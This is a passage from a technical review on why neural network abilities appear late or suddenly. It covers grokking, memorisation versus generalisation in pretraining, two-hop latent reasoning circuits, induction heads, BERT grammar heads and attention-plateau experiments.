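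Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tried a similar mixture and got a different result. They trained models to add and subtract single digits, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7, and to recite 50 capital cities. Trained on arithmetic alone, a model with 1,460 parameters solved all four missing problems, while larger models solved none. No model trained on both tasks together solved any of the four. The largest had 10.65 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the smallest, and it still failed after 1.5 million training steps.

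Four missing problems are very few. The small model's success was also narrow, as it got none right when tested on additions with numbers up to 19, excluding those it could already have seen. The experiment is too small to refute Huang and colleagues, but it shows that adding parameters doesn't always restore the ability that a memorisation task suppresses.

### Memorising during pretraining

Huang and colleagues' analogy with pretraining is imperfect because a language model is trained on most of its text about once. Memorising a passage word for word helps little if the passage never appears again, although names, facts and common phrases do recur.

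Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the closest test of competition in language models. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, they trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of which the models saw only once. In a typical set of runs, 10% of the tokens came from a small sample repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters predict new text only about as well as one with 400 million.

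Repeating a sample a few times did little harm, as did repeating a much smaller sample very many times. The damage was greatest in between, where the model was just becoming able to memorise the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising takes up a large share of the model's capacity at that point. Which model sizes were affected depended on the number of repeats. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while billion-parameter models performed like models 0.8 times their size. This resembles the dip in Huang and colleagues' modular addition experiments, where medium-sized models also did worst.

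The repeated text damaged copying, a general skill, more than it damaged overall performance. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful rate of repetition, models copied as badly as models a third of their size, but their loss on ordinary new text was only as bad as that of a model about 15% smaller. The attention pattern that marks induction heads also weakened more than overall performance did. Memorising can therefore interfere with a known general circuit in language models. But the researchers repeated the text deliberately, and the interference weakened copying in models that would otherwise have learned it. They did not show that ordinary pretraining text delays an ability until models reach a certain size.

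Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, looked for grokking in more ordinary training. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they showed it 50 sequences of random tokens, then repeated the beginning of one, and the model had to supply the last six tokens of that sequence. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

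The timing depended on the number of updates rather than the amount of text. Lv and colleagues halved and doubled the number of sequences in each update, and in every case the model learned to copy after about 38,000 updates. Higher learning rates made the model learn to copy earlier, as did dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Induction heads formed in shallower layers before deeper ones.

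These results suggest that building the copying mechanism takes a certain amount of optimisation, much as the weights in Barak and colleagues' parity networks had to grow before they affected accuracy. The results are weaker evidence for grokking, because Lv and colleagues compared the loss on ordinary text with accuracy on random tokens, which is a different task, and did not show that the model had relied on memorised text before the surge. Indifference to the amount of data is also not typical of grokking, since Power and colleagues found that removing a small part of the training set lengthened the delay considerably.

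Exact-match scoring may also exaggerate the surge, since a model had to get all six tokens right. Lv and colleagues report that a continuous measure of how much the model benefits from earlier text stabilised after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before the surge. They infer that copying within ordinary text had already levelled off by then. Another possible explanation for the surge is that an early copying circuit slowly became reliable enough to copy six random tokens in a row.

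### Local transitions in a larger model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues tested ten checkpoints from its pretraining on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist science, after briefly finetuning each checkpoint (training it further) to follow instructions.

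Li and colleagues counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. Different texts were memorised at very different times. Stable gains on the tests came later, and the model had to memorise far more text before it improved at mathematics and programming than before it improved at common sense and science. They conclude that grokking does occur in pretraining, but at different times for different groups of data rather than for the whole model at once. If so, many delayed transitions could average out to a smooth overall curve.

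To show these transitions, they grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired groups with similar content. In each pair, accuracy on the test questions rose sharply well after the loss on the training texts had levelled off. But the method makes a sharp rise almost inevitable, because accuracy has to jump at a particular checkpoint if a group contains only questions that the model starts answering correctly there. The delay between the loss levelling off and accuracy rising is more informative than the jump, though it depends on how well the pairing matches texts to the questions they help with.

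"Memorised" also has an unusual meaning here. Since OLMoE saw most of its text only about once, it could have a low loss on a passage before training on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might count this as generalisation. Low loss on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that a memorising circuit produced it, so the study can't establish that one kind of circuit replaced another.

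Their evidence about the model's internals is more original. They recorded which experts processed each text in each layer and compared these pathways using edit distance. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the pathways for different texts became more alike, especially in the early layers. Each text's path from layer to layer also became more regular. These changes tracked test performance closely in all four subjects, with absolute correlations above 0.9, while the training loss did not track it consistently.

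The model therefore kept changing internally after its loss on those texts had stopped falling. Shared pathways could mean that it was using the same mechanisms for more inputs, as the circuit explanation would predict. However, knowing which experts the model used doesn't show what they compute, and Li and colleagues did not alter the pathways to see whether performance changed. The correlations also come from fewer than a dozen checkpoints of one model, so they could arise simply because both quantities change steadily as training continues.

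### What finetuning shows about smaller models

Further training on a task should help small models if they lack the ability only because ordinary pretraining hasn't led them to the solution, but it shouldn't help much if they have no room for the ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this question in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, although their main aim was to forecast when abilities would appear.

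They used checkpoints from OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without finetuning, and with only a few worked examples in the input, none of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did much better than guessing on four standard tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The two larger models passed that level during their training. Like Du and colleagues, Snell and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, and they described each curve with a simple formula:

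accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Accuracy stays at a base level B until the loss falls below a threshold E, then rises with slope A.

After finetuning on a task, the curves had the same shape but the threshold moved to a higher loss, so weaker models now had the ability. Using more finetuning examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues fitted the movement with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They fitted this formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone, then extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On all four tests, it predicted the loss at which the larger models would begin to improve to within 0.1. On MMLU and GSM8K the predictions worked for models trained with about four times as much computation as those used to make them, and on the other two tests for about twice as much.

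Some of the improvement from finetuning is trivial. For example, a model can learn which answers are most common, and always giving the most common answer on GSM8K scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues attribute a rise in the base level B to such effects, but these effects don't explain why accuracy starts to climb at a higher loss after finetuning.

Models between the two thresholds can't have failed before finetuning for lack of parameters, since finetuning adds none. Why weaker models still fail after finetuning is less clear. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with many seeds suggest that some tasks do have a minimum model size. But in Snell and colleagues' data, early checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model fail where later ones succeed after the same finetuning, though all have the same number of parameters. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss also respond similarly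 to finetuning. Over this range, success seems to depend more on what a model has already learned than on its capacity.

Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. In the first case, pretraining had not yet formed the necessary circuit, and finetuning completes it. In the second, the circuit already exists, but the model doesn't use it when given only a prompt. Accuracy curves look the same in either case. To tell them apart, researchers would have to identify the circuit in a finetuned model and check whether it was present before finetuning.

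## Two-hop reasoning with and without a generalising circuit

To find out whether a late rise in accuracy means that a circuit has formed, researchers need a task in which they can observe both. Many use questions that combine two facts. Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. It can complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in" either by recalling a memorised answer or by identifying the wife as Michelle and then looking up her birth year.

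Researchers call this a two-hop question and Michelle the bridge entity. Her name doesn't appear in the question, and the model has to give the year as its next token, without writing it out first. A model that uses the general method must therefore represent Michelle somewhere in its layers, and researchers can look for that representation.

### A circuit with two stores of facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on facts about an invented world for *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). In their main setting, the world had 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. The models trained on every fact individually, but the researchers left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. They could then test the models on new combinations of the other 95% and on pairs of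 the reserved facts, which the models had never had to combine with anything.

After about 14,000 steps, a model got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts had not passed 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on pairs of reserved facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

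Wang and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens and patching. A transformer normally converts only its last layer's state into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer, and researchers read off the token with the highest logit. If that token is "Michelle", the state presumably represents her. For patching, the researchers changed one token of a question so that the answer changed, copied a single internal state from the run on the changed question into the run on the original, and counted how often this changed the original run's answer.

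The circuit splits at the fifth layer. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The upper layers use it and the second relation to look up the second fact. The logit lens showed the bridge entity at the fifth layer even before the late rise in accuracy, but patching that state had little effect on the answer, so the model was probably recalling memorised answers. The effect of patching then grew smoothly as accuracy rose, so the second half of the circuit formed gradually, much as the wave circuit did in modular addition.

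Wang and colleagues explain the switch by circuit efficiency, using the number of facts a circuit stores as a rough measure. With 7.2 two-hop questions per ordinary fact, a model that memorises everything stores 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, or 313,600 items. The general method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. With 18 questions per fact, memorising takes 724,000 items, while the general method still needs at most 80,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their ratio stays the same.

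This would explain why the number of questions per fact strongly affected how soon the models generalised, while the size of the dataset did not. In modular addition, by contrast, a larger dataset favours the rule. Stronger weight decay also sped up the switch, as the efficiency theory predicts, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the parameter norm of either circuit.

### Why reserved facts fail

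The circuit looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, so a fact must be stored in both places to serve as either step. Storing a fact in the upper layers helps during training only if some training question uses it as the second step, and no training question uses reserved facts this way. For pairs of reserved facts, the model still found the right bridge entity, but the upper layers had no second fact to retrieve.

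Wang and colleagues found no such failure when the task was to identify the older of two people. The model learned to do this with reserved facts too. It can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

One remedy for two-hop questions is to make the upper layers reuse the lower layers' parameters, so that both can draw on the same stored facts. When Wang and colleagues did this, accuracy on reserved pairs eventually rose, though much later than on ordinary ones. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues found the same with a four-layer block in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). The block learned to combine reserved facts only when it was applied two or more times in a row. A standard eight-layer transformer, which performs as much computation as two passes through the block, stayed at zero accuracy.

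Sharing parameters also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learned Michelle's birth year from the word "Michelle" in its input, so it can reuse that fact only if its internal state for Michelle resembles the one the word produces. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.81 with shared parameters and about 0 without them. The shared-parameter models answered 84% of questions about pairs of reserved facts in an invented world, and 66% when the facts came from Wikidata and were written as ordinary sentences.

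A standard transformer can also learn to combine reserved facts if its training data present them differently. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed the model each fact a second time with a placeholder token in front, so that the fact sat where it would as the second step of a question. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model reached full accuracy on reserved pairs, but only if the ordinary facts also appeared in the new format. In the full-sized world, the model had still not reached full accuracy when training ended.

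The standard transformer therefore fails more because of where training stores its facts than because of how many it can hold. Wang and colleagues' larger models learned in fewer steps but failed on the same questions, which supports this view.

### A late rise without the expected circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a late rise in accuracy and the formation of this circuit always occur together in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They trained only transformers with shared parameters, using an invented world of the same size and reserving the same share of facts. The models saw 18 two-hop questions per ordinary fact. At that ratio, Wang and colleagues' standard model had reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts before it finished fitting its training data. He and colleagues therefore studied the late rise in accuracy on reserved pairs.

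Their first model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right bridge entity began to appear in the middle layers for reserved pairs. The model learned to use it for the final answer only after that, and the process was complete after about 1 million steps.

A second model received extra training questions that each combined one reserved fact with one ordinary fact. The reserved fact was the first step in some questions and the second step in others. This model learned to answer questions about reserved pairs within about 300,000 steps, reaching the same solution as the first model without the long delay. Whenever it answered correctly, the logit lens showed the bridge entity in the middle layers.

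He and colleagues conclude that the path from question to bridge entity to answer forms early, for ordinary facts, and that the late rise comes from connecting the reserved facts to it. A score can therefore jump because a model starts using an existing circuit more widely. Someone who tested only reserved pairs would date the circuit's formation hundreds of thousands of steps too late.

This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' account of the late rise on ordinary facts. With fewer questions per fact, that rise accompanied the growth of the circuit's second half. The two studies describe different late rises, which cannot be told apart from an accuracy curve alone.

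He and colleagues trained a third model with extra questions that used the reserved facts only as the second step. Its accuracy on reserved pairs also rose late, but when it answered correctly, its middle layers did not contain the correct bridge entity. The researchers call this "fake" grokking. They do not say how the model reached its answers instead.

They then finetuned the models on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 of the old ones, and the two-hop questions answerable from those old facts, to see how far each model's method would transfer.

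| Extra training questions | Accuracy on reserved pairs | Bridge entity in the middle layers | Combining new facts with old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises late, complete by about 1 million steps | Yes | Works if the new fact is the first step |
| Reserved facts as first step and as second step | Rises within about 300,000 steps | Yes | Works if the new fact is the first step |
| Reserved facts as second step only | Rises late | No | Fails |

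The first two models could use a new fact as the first step of a question almost immediately. When the new fact was the second step, they found the right bridge entity but failed to answer correctly without another long period of training or many more examples. These models share parameters between layers, so the second step could in principle access the new fact. Sharing parameters therefore does not make every stored fact immediately usable, and even this fully developed circuit does not implement a rule that applies to every fact the model learns.

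### How much the logit lens can tell

He and colleagues relied mainly on the logit lens and defined the circuit by whether the bridge entity is readable in the middle layers. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution about this. In their standard transformer, the logit lens found the right bridge entity for 92% of ordinary facts while the model was still only memorising and could not answer new two-hop questions.

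The bridge entity can be readable even when no later layer uses it, because a transformer processes text from left to right. The model's state after "Barack's wife" is the same whether the text stops there or goes on to ask about a birth year, and training on single facts already teaches the model to produce "Michelle" at that point.

A model may also use a bridge entity that the logit lens cannot detect. Ye and colleagues trained a model with a reward for representing the bridge entity in readable form, but the model soon stopped using that form. The third model in the study by He and colleagues might likewise have used a bridge entity that the logit lens missed. Its failure with new facts is separate evidence that it worked differently from the other two models, but doesn't show how it worked.

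Other measurements followed the models' behaviour more closely. Ye and colleagues found that a model's states for the same entity became more alike across questions as it learned to answer new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching, replacing the state for the bridge entity in one question with a state for the same entity from a different fact and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. It rarely did early in training. The success rate rose with accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts, and later with accuracy on questions whose first step was a reserved fact.

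The evidence for separating late generalisation from circuit formation is narrow in other ways. He et al. tried only a few training mixes, because each run could take more than a million steps, and they don't claim that their results hold for transformers without shared parameters. But one clear case is enough to show that a late rise does not prove that a particular circuit has formed.

### Two-hop questions in ordinary language models

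Models trained on English text fail in much the same way. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A model answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. Extra text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about them to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2%. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better on those other people than one with 124 million.

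In larger pretrained models, the second step also seems to be the weak point. Venuto and Venuto cite Yang and colleagues, who found that the signs of a correct first step get stronger as models grow, while the second step hardly improves. They also cite Biran and colleagues, who copied internal states from later layers into earlier ones and got the right answer to up to 66% of the questions a model had failed. On those questions, the model had both facts but found the bridge entity too late to use it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after finetuning on invented facts, could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine one with a real fact.

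Less is known about how the ability develops during pretraining. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested whether checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, could repeat a given token. It reports that models learn in pretraining to map an entity to itself, which could help them use the result of the first step as input to the second. But a model that can repeat a word may not be able to use it in a second reasoning step.

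The way language models train may also make the circuit harder to form or keep. The controlled experiments usually train a model only on the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on every token in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. Their standard and shared-parameter transformers answered almost no questions whose bridge entity had been absent from the two-hop training examples. A model they designed for the task began to answer such questions but then got worse at them, though it still recalled both facts.

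Scale seems to matter when the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and a few statements about who was born in the same year as whom. With nothing else in the prompt, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored more than five points away from the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they did not reliably beat it.

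That looks like the beginning of an emergent ability, but the circuit may not need a large model. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on a similar task, in which the prompt also contained irrelevant statements. It guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy, and they worked out how it had learned to ignore the irrelevant statements. If the two tasks need similar circuits, the larger models are big enough to contain the circuit but have difficulty learning it from general text.

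Model size matters more clearly when reasoning involves longer chains of facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the training data it needs grows exponentially.

Some commercial models released in 2025 could answer many such questions about real facts without writing out any steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 31%. These scores don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro has a circuit that Opus 4 lacks, or whether both have one and Gemini 3 Pro can use more of its facts in the second step.

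## Language models at the moment an ability appears

Researchers can test checkpoints from a single training run to find out when a language model acquired an ability, and look for a mechanism that appeared at the same time. The best-documented case is the prediction of repeated text, which depends on induction heads.

### How an induction head completes a repeated sequence

Suppose a model has read the random tokens "lamp nine fox cup lamp nine" and has to predict the next one. Nothing in its training text makes "fox" likely after "nine", so the model can only get the answer from earlier in the sequence. An induction circuit can do this with two attention heads. The earlier head records the previous token at every position. At the final "nine", the later head computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key computed from the internal state at each position. Only the key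 at "fox" matches, because the token recorded there is "nine". That position therefore receives nearly all the attention weight, and the logit of "fox" rises.

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Matches the current token, "nine"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | No |
| 2 | nine | lamp | No |
| 3 | fox | nine | **Yes** |
| 4 | cup | fox | No |
| 5 | lamp | cup | No |
| 6 | nine | lamp | No |

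Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such sequences, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the attended token's logit. They chose this behavioural definition because they could read the mechanism directly from the parameters only in small models without MLPs.

### From correlation to ablation

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was less than 0.15 early in training, grew to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the probability assigned to the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period, which was 1 or 2% of training for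 the large models.

The models' predictions, including their mistakes, changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Models with a single layer formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning. That is weak evidence, since such models differ from deeper ones in many ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one head could do the work of two. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

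new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that the heads contribute, but their share is less certain because some in-context learning may come from attention heads and MLPs working together. The researchers did no ablations on their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence as follows.

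| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, which weakens the evidence from timing. The paper also describes a plausible common cause. At this point in training, models may be learning in general how one layer can use another's output, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible at once. Larger models have more heads for building those other circuits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that met the definition of an induction head also matched words across English, French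 and German. These examples make a wider role for induction heads in large models plausible, but they don't measure it.

Models of very different sizes ended training with about the same amount of in-context learning. So the ability jumps during training, but the only clear jump with scale is between one-layer and two-layer models.

### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a mechanism for grammar and intervened on it during training. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. When the last word of "the bird builds ugly nests" is hidden, the model can predict it better by attending to "builds", the verb whose object is missing, and to "ugly", which describes that object. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical links like these.

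The researchers measured how accurately the heads' attention patterns recovered these links. To test the ability, they gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which one each model rated more probable. In all three training runs, attention to grammatical neighbours rose abruptly, and accuracy on the sentence pairs began to climb soon afterwards. Both changes occurred during a steep drop in training loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and both still appeared when the researchers used continuous scores.

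They then added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages such attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Prediction loss | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
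| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Changing the training avoids a problem with ablation. Removing a component from a finished network may hurt performance merely because other components have adapted to it. Here the network could develop without the mechanism from the start, and it still ended up worse at grammar.

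Chen and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is necessary for grammatical ability, but their results support only a weaker claim. Guessing scores 50%, so the models without the mechanism kept most of their advantage over guessing, and the researchers accept that these models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discouraged attention to words that are useful for many reasons, which could lower accuracy by itself. Encouraging the mechanism did not improve accuracy, and among ordinary training runs with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar, possibly because the ability needs only a certain minimum of such attention.

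The timing of the penalty mattered too. At about 6,000 steps, models that couldn't attend to grammatical neighbours improved abruptly by some other strategy. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before this point, the grammatical pattern formed sooner than usual. When they lifted it much later, grammatical attention never rose abruptly. The network seems to keep whichever strategy develops first. All these models were the same size, so the experiment can't explain why an ability would depend on scale.

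### Transplanting attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a mechanism brings about an ability in an ordinary language model. Besides the copying task, they had the Pythia models finish a word that was split into two tokens and had already appeared in the text, continue a numbered list, and complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer in the last task is "Mary".

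On these tasks, as with copying, the ability appeared at different steps in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. These results also help to explain why Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of runs at a single size, because training may stop before a slower run acquires the ability.

The researchers counted a run as having an ability from the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most probable. They then patched attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint.

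1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and saved the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt and replaced one head's pattern with the saved one. They left the head's other parameters alone, including those that determine what information it passes on.
3. They recorded how much this raised the probability of the right answer, and repeated the procedure for every head.
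4. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all their patterns at once.

Replacing the attention patterns of several heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer patterns recovered less, so the ability depended on several heads together. In the copying task, two of the heads had changed from attending nearly uniformly to showing the patterns of an induction circuit, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head put much of its attention on "John" at the earlier checkpoint and had moved most of that attention to "Mary" by the later one.

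The earlier checkpoint could thus already turn the right attention patterns into the right answer, but it didn't yet produce those patterns. This evidence is more specific than the evidence for induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' large models, and it comes from models with MLPs trained on ordinary text. However, a head's attention pattern depends on the output of every layer below it, so the transplanted patterns may reflect changes elsewhere in the network. The experiment therefore doesn't identify which parameters had to change.

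### How much the patching experiment can bear

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the answer to one prompt, then used the same answer to demonstrate that effect. Some of the heads may have helped only on that prompt. A stronger test would choose the heads on one prompt and measure the improvement on another.

The researchers checked whether different copying prompts led to the same heads. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, two prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 heads. Their measure of overlap was almost five times what random choice would give. The overlap was 10 heads in one run but only 2 in another, barely more than chance. So in most runs the copying circuit seems to have a core of heads shared across prompts, plus others that matter only for particular prompts.

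Only those seven runs copied every test prompt correctly. All ten had succeeded on the single prompt in the main experiment, so whether a run has the ability can depend on the test. Even within a run, the probability of the right answer jumped at different steps for different prompts. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may suddenly learn how to copy but learn more gradually when to do so.

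The success criterion is also a threshold, which could make a gradual improvement look sudden. The probability of the right answer rose sharply too, which counts against scoring being the whole explanation. But a steady change in logits can produce a steep change in probability. With two possible answers, the right one's probability rises from 12% to 88% as its logit goes from 2 below the other's to 2 above it.

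After the first 512 steps, the checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart, which makes it hard to tell how sudden the changes were. Pythia models train on about 2 billion tokens in that interval, compared with the 2.5 billion tokens over which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A circuit that grew steadily over hundreds of steps would appear to form instantly.

The largest model in the experiment was also smaller than the smallest of Du and colleagues' three main models, and all the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

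### Why an attention pattern can take so long to find

At the start of training, an attention head spreads its weight almost evenly across the tokens. If the right answer depends on one token out of 512, that token gets about 0.2% of the weight and has almost no influence on the output. The training signal for attending to that token is therefore weak.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed this problem in a simplified model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each a list of d numbers, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn to attend to that vector and to convert it into the answer. If Δ is the amount by which the last vector's attention score exceeds the others, its share of the attention is

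share = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^(−Δ))

| Lead in attention score (Δ) | Share of attention, T = 8 | Share of attention, T = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 89% | 10% |
| 6 | 98% | 44% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 85% |

A lead of 2 gives the right vector half the attention in the short sequence, but a lead of 4 gives it only a tenth in the long one.

Let w measure how well the model has learned to convert the vector into the answer. Both w and Δ start at zero, and near the start of training they grow at roughly these speeds:

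speed of w = (1 + Δ) / (T × √d)

speed of Δ = w / (T × √d)

The attention score can't start growing until the model has learned something about using the vector, because until then attending to it brings no benefit. Once both are growing, each speeds up the other, and the loss falls suddenly after a long plateau. The hidden growth resembles that of the weights in Barak and colleagues' parity networks.

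The equations predict that the plateau lengthens in proportion to T × √d, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, and simulations of the simplified model closely matched this prediction. In a two-layer transformer trained with a standard method, longer sequences and larger vectors still lengthened the plateau, but with different exponents. So the theory is more reliable for predicting which tasks will take longer than for predicting how much longer they will take.

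### Giving the network the right pattern

If finding the pattern causes the delay, supplying it should remove the delay. Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* on a one-layer transformer with one attention head. The network read 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 9, 14, 5, the output begins 3, 12, 6, 2.

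The network soon learned to copy the first number but made little progress on the sums until its loss suddenly dropped. The share of attention on the correct positions was already rising before the drop, so the pattern formed more gradually than the ability. The researchers multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant throughout training. A factor of 10 made the network learn much sooner, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn later.

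Gopalani and Hu also took the embeddings and the parameters that set the attention pattern from a trained network, froze them in a new network, and trained the rest from scratch. The new network learned quickly, with no significant plateau. When they froze the trained MLP instead, the new network still had a long plateau. In this task, learning where to attend was the slow part, and learning to add the numbers was comparatively easy. They don't know why the attention pattern forms so slowly.

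Baherwani and colleagues used a similar intervention to study what makes a pattern hard to find. In one of their artificial tasks, the network reads 16 bits and has to output 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. The loss fell in jumps, each corresponding to one output bit. At one jump they examined closely, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the three correct positions.

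The difficulty depended on how many input bits determined each answer. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, it had the most trouble when each answer depended on about half of them. With 32, it learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible bit combinations may partly explain this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8. When every bit matters, uniform attention is already correct.

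With 16 bits, 8 of which mattered, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores at the right positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

Their other task used rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The network had to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. With extra attention on the relevant cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Increasing the number of rules usually left the initial plateau unchanged, although it should affect how hard the task is once the network attends to the relevant cells.

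### What larger models might gain

These experiments suggest one reason larger models acquire some abilities sooner. In both artificial tasks, adding attention heads lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a pattern independently, so having more heads raises the chance that one will find it.

To separate the effect of the number of heads from that of network size, they kept the width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads. Even 128 heads of width 1 learned the parity task quickly, but heads this narrow learned slowly on the coloured cells, probably because each head also had to carry information about the rule.

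Adding layers, by contrast, had mixed results. Networks with 8 or 12 layers did not learn the parity task within 10,000 steps, although a single layer was enough. Deeper networks did better on the coloured cells with many rules. The larger Pythia models have more layers and greater width as well as more heads, so the search explanation remains untested in language models.

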